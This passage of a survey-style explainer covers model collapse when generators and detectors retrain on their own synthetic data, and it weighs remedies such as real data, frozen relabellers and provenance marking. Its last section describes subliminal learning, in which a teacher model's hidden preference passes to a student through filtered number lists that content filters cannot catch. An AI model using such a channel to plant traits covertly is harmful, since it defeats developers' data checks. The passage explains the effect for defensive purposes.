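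The generated images lost variety, and the spread of their CLIP embeddings shrank four times as fast as when the same model trained on real photographs. Background detail disappeared and colours became more saturated. The images also matched their captions better, because the model dropped objects that the captions did not mention. A factory that checked only whether each picture fitted the prompt "a cracked tile" could therefore see its scores improve while its pictures became less varied.

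Another side effect was that the model drew more women after ten rounds when asked for pictures of people in ten occupations, although the captions contained no gendered words. Turning down the saturation after each round mostly reversed this.

BLIP-2's captions became more varied, using about 200 more distinct tokens after ten rounds than after training on human captions, but their grammar got worse. They fitted the photographs better for the first three rounds and then gradually worse. Falling variety is therefore not a reliable warning sign of collapse in captions. The researchers think the captions became more varied because a model that turns images into text takes on some of the images' variety.

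The table shows quality after the tenth round. BLEU-4 measures how many four-word sequences a caption shares with human ones. Higher BLEU-4 and lower FID are better.

| Training data | Image FID | Caption BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Each round's own output | 253.2 | 0.017 |
| Output of the original, unadapted model only | 242.1 | 0.039 |
| Own output, relabelled by a frozen model | 223.1 | 0.032 |
| Image and caption models trained on each other | 312.5 | 0.009 |

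The FID in the second row is nearly as bad as in the full loop, even though the training data there never came from a retrained model. The two scores differ by 11, which is not much more than the spread of 5 to 6 in each, so the loop itself explains little of the poor score. The researchers also evaluated the images in groups of only 200, which inflates the FID, so only comparisons between rows mean much.

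Relabelling used a frozen BLIP-2 to write a new caption for each generated image, so each image was paired with a description of what it showed instead of its original prompt. This lowered the FID by 30. In a separate test without relabelling, mixing images from a frozen FLUX.1 into each round's training data lowered the FID from 253.2 to 194.2. For captions, the gain from relabelling was within the uncertainty. Training both models together gave the worst results for both images and captions, because neither model stayed fixed while the other changed.

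The experiment is small, and 1,000 everyday photographs differ from 50 photographs of tiles. The factory would also probably use LoRA, which can change the model less.

### When does a loop stay near the truth?

*Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025) studies models that are repeatedly retrained on their own samples. It covers exponential families, a class of simple distributions that includes the bell curve and the coin toss. In each round, the model is fitted to samples it generated, so the averages that define it drift by chance, with no tendency to return. For many of these distributions, the drift ends only at an extreme that the model cannot leave.

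For example, suppose 2 of the 50 real cracks are hairlines, and the generator learns these proportions exactly and draws the next 50 cracks at random from them. The chance that it draws no hairline is $0.96^{50}$, or 13%, and if that happens, no hairline will appear again. If the loop runs long enough, all the cracks will be of one type. The chance that they are all hairlines is 2 in 50, the original share of hairlines.

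Adding a single real data point to each round can prevent this collapse, even when generated samples vastly outnumber it. Regularisation, which pulls a model's parameters towards preset values, can also prevent it, though in one of Jangjoo and colleagues' examples it fails without outside data. A model that avoids collapse in this sense can still be inaccurate. In the replacement loop for crack lengths, with the spread fixed at 10 mm, one new real length per round keeps the average within about 7 mm of the truth. Keeping it within 1.4 mm would take about 30 new real lengths per round.

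Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, study when repeated fitting on accumulating data remains consistent, meaning that the model approaches the truth as the number of samples per round, $n$, grows. They prove that it does if the model's probabilities change smoothly with its parameters and a few standard conditions hold. $n$ needs to grow only slowly with the number of rounds. The error is then proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$ and does not depend on the number of rounds, even when real data are a tiny share of the total.

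Barzilai and Shamir also construct a case that fails in the second round. The real data lie evenly between 0 and 1, but the model can also place a little probability between 2 and 3, including in a very narrow, tall spike. After the first round, the model is almost perfect and gives that region a probability of roughly $1/(4n)$. If it then generates $n$ new samples, the chance that at least one lands there is about one in five, however large $n$ is. The next model can make that stray sample extremely probable by putting the spike on it, which moves the model far from the real distribution even though all the real data are still in the training set. Barzilai and Shamir think this kind of failure needs a model whose output changes enormously with a tiny change in its parameters. An adapter that overfits one photograph may come closer to that condition than a model trained on millions.

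Loops can also involve labels alone, so they are a risk for detectors as well as generators. The factory might use its current detector to label new photographs, then train the next detector on all the labels collected so far. Amin and colleagues analyse this situation, assuming that in each round a share $\alpha$ of the new labels comes from the latest model and the rest are correct, with no record of which is which. Each new model is the one that makes the fewest mistakes on the pooled data, a standard procedure called empirical risk minimisation.

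When more than half of the labels come from the detector ($\alpha > 1/2$), the error can stall above zero. Suppose the first training set contains no hairlines and the detector happens to label them "intact". In later rounds, the detector labels hairlines "intact", people label them "cracked", and the next detector learns whichever label is more common. If 60% of the labels come from the detector, the wrong labels have a 20% chance of staying in the majority forever. At 80%, the chance is 60%. At 50% or less, the correct labels are certain to catch up eventually.

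Amin and colleagues design two training methods that avoid the trap for any $\alpha$ below 1. One works because, in their setting, a label that contradicts the previous model must be correct. A simpler option for the factory is to record who or what supplied each label.

Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, extend the analysis to several models that train on one another. They say a model collapses when the ratio of its error to that of a model trained on the same number of real examples grows without limit. They draw an arrow from model A to model B whenever B trains on A's output. Real data and frozen models count as stable sources because they never change. A learning model will collapse if no stable source reaches it, directly or through other models, and so will every model that trains on its output.

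On this account, real data do not always protect a model from collapse. Suppose the factory trains each new generator on its real photographs and on images from a supplier whose generator trains only on its own output. The factory's generator will collapse too, even if most of its training images are real. A model trained entirely on generated data is safe, however, if the generators behind it draw only on stable sources. This is true of a crack detector trained on images from a generator fine-tuned on real photographs.

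Wu and colleagues prove this for linear regression and a broad class of standard statistical estimators, but not for diffusion models. Their result still fits the findings of Hu, Rostami and Thomason, where a frozen captioner helped and two models learning from each other did worst.

### Questions written by the model, answers checked by another

In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a more careful loop on language models. In each round, the current model writes new questions, and a stronger model, GPT-5 mini, checks and corrects the answers. The new examples join all the earlier ones, including the original human data. The team then fine-tunes the original model on the whole collection, instead of continuing from the previous round's model.

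Their own method, KITE, estimates which skills the model lacks, prompts for questions about them, and raises the probability of less likely tokens to vary the questions. It then keeps the questions on which the model's sampled answers disagree moderately, much as *RISE* does. A simpler method, Self-Instruct, asks the model for new tasks based on a few examples. The table gives average accuracy in per cent over four reasoning tests after five rounds.

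| Model | Before training | Human data only | With Self-Instruct | With KITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B | 71.10 | 71.92 | 71.45 | 72.86 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 59.54 | 60.70 | 60.04 | 61.52 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 46.32 | 47.48 | 46.70 | 48.44 |
| Llama-3-8B | 43.45 | 44.55 | 43.90 | 45.23 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 57.22 | 58.45 | 57.56 | 59.19 |

No average fell below the starting point, but adding Self-Instruct's questions gave worse results than the human data alone for all five models. KITE beat the human data by 0.7 to 1.0 points. Over nine rounds of KITE on Llama-3.2-3B, scores rose on every test, by smaller and smaller amounts.

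An average score can hide losses in individual skills. On school arithmetic problems, training Llama-3-8B on accumulated synthetic data improved skills that were already strong, such as handling money, but weakened algebra and scheduling, which were already weak. If a tile generator behaved the same way, it would get better at obvious cracks and worse at hairline cracks, so the factory should track each type of crack separately.

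The checker brings outside knowledge into every round, so the loop is not closed. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that part of the result is distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a stronger one. In another test, on encyclopaedia text and without the weakness estimates, repeated training on ordinary samples raised the model's perplexity on real text in every round, while KITE kept it stable.

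### Loops in narrow domains

In a narrow domain, the loop is easy to avoid because the real data need little storage. The factory can keep its 50 photographs, add any new real cracks, and fine-tune the same published base model on all of them each time. Adding last year's synthetic cracks would give the new generator no more information about the kiln, unless inspectors had sorted them. If the factory wants to retrain a generator on its own output, the experiments suggest keeping one component frozen. Liang and colleagues did this with their question writer, using its original version to edit the questions in both rounds.

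Public datasets could lead researchers to train generators on generated data unintentionally. Wu and colleagues cite evidence that generated examples have already entered benchmark datasets and crowdsourced labels. In a small field, one generated collection can outnumber all the real data. Moroianu and colleagues generated 565,154 chest X-rays with RoentGen-v2, while their comparison model trained on 66,000 real ones. If someone pooled the two sets without marking which images were generated, about 90% would be synthetic, and the next team to fine-tune a generator on the pool would be training mostly on RoentGen-v2's output. The publisher can prevent this by marking each image's origin. Someone who downloads an unmarked collection could try a detector. Detectors separate some generators' images from real ones almost perfectly, but they may miss images from generators they weren't trained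 on.

### Traits passed on in a single round

Generated data can also change a student's behaviour in one round, even when the data seems unrelated to the change. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. A language model is instructed to love cats and then continues lists of random numbers. A program removes any output that contains anything but numbers. Another copy of the model, without the instruction, trains on the remaining lists and afterwards often names the cat as its favourite animal.

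Unlike model collapse, subliminal learning needs only one round of training on generated data and may leave the student's abilities intact. It also seems to require that the teacher and student share a base model. Xie and Hu (2026) note in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* that Cloud and colleagues did not observe it when the base models differed.

Nief and colleagues fine-tuned student models on 10,000 lists of numbers at different LoRA ranks. In the test of whether a preference for wolves would transfer, Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training, 20.8% after training at rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22.0% at rank 256. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning. The best rank differed between animals, and a preference for dolphins did not transfer at any rank.

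The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. At rank 32, wolves appeared in 50.4% of answers when training and testing used the same system prompt, but in only 12.9% when the system prompt was empty at test time. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is fragile. Their explanation may not apply to OpenAI's models, where Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably, because OpenAI does not publish how its fine-tuning service works.

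A crack detector built on ResNet probably can't pick up traits this way, because it shares no base model with FLUX. The risk is more relevant to multimodal language models, whose generators and students often start from the same model. Cheng and colleagues, for example, used LLaVA-v1.6 for both. A project that fine-tunes with LoRA and keeps the same prompt in training and use would also meet the conditions under which Nief and colleagues saw the strongest transfer. Filtering the text for unwanted content would not catch a trait carried by lists of numbers. Starting the student from a different base model is a simple precaution.
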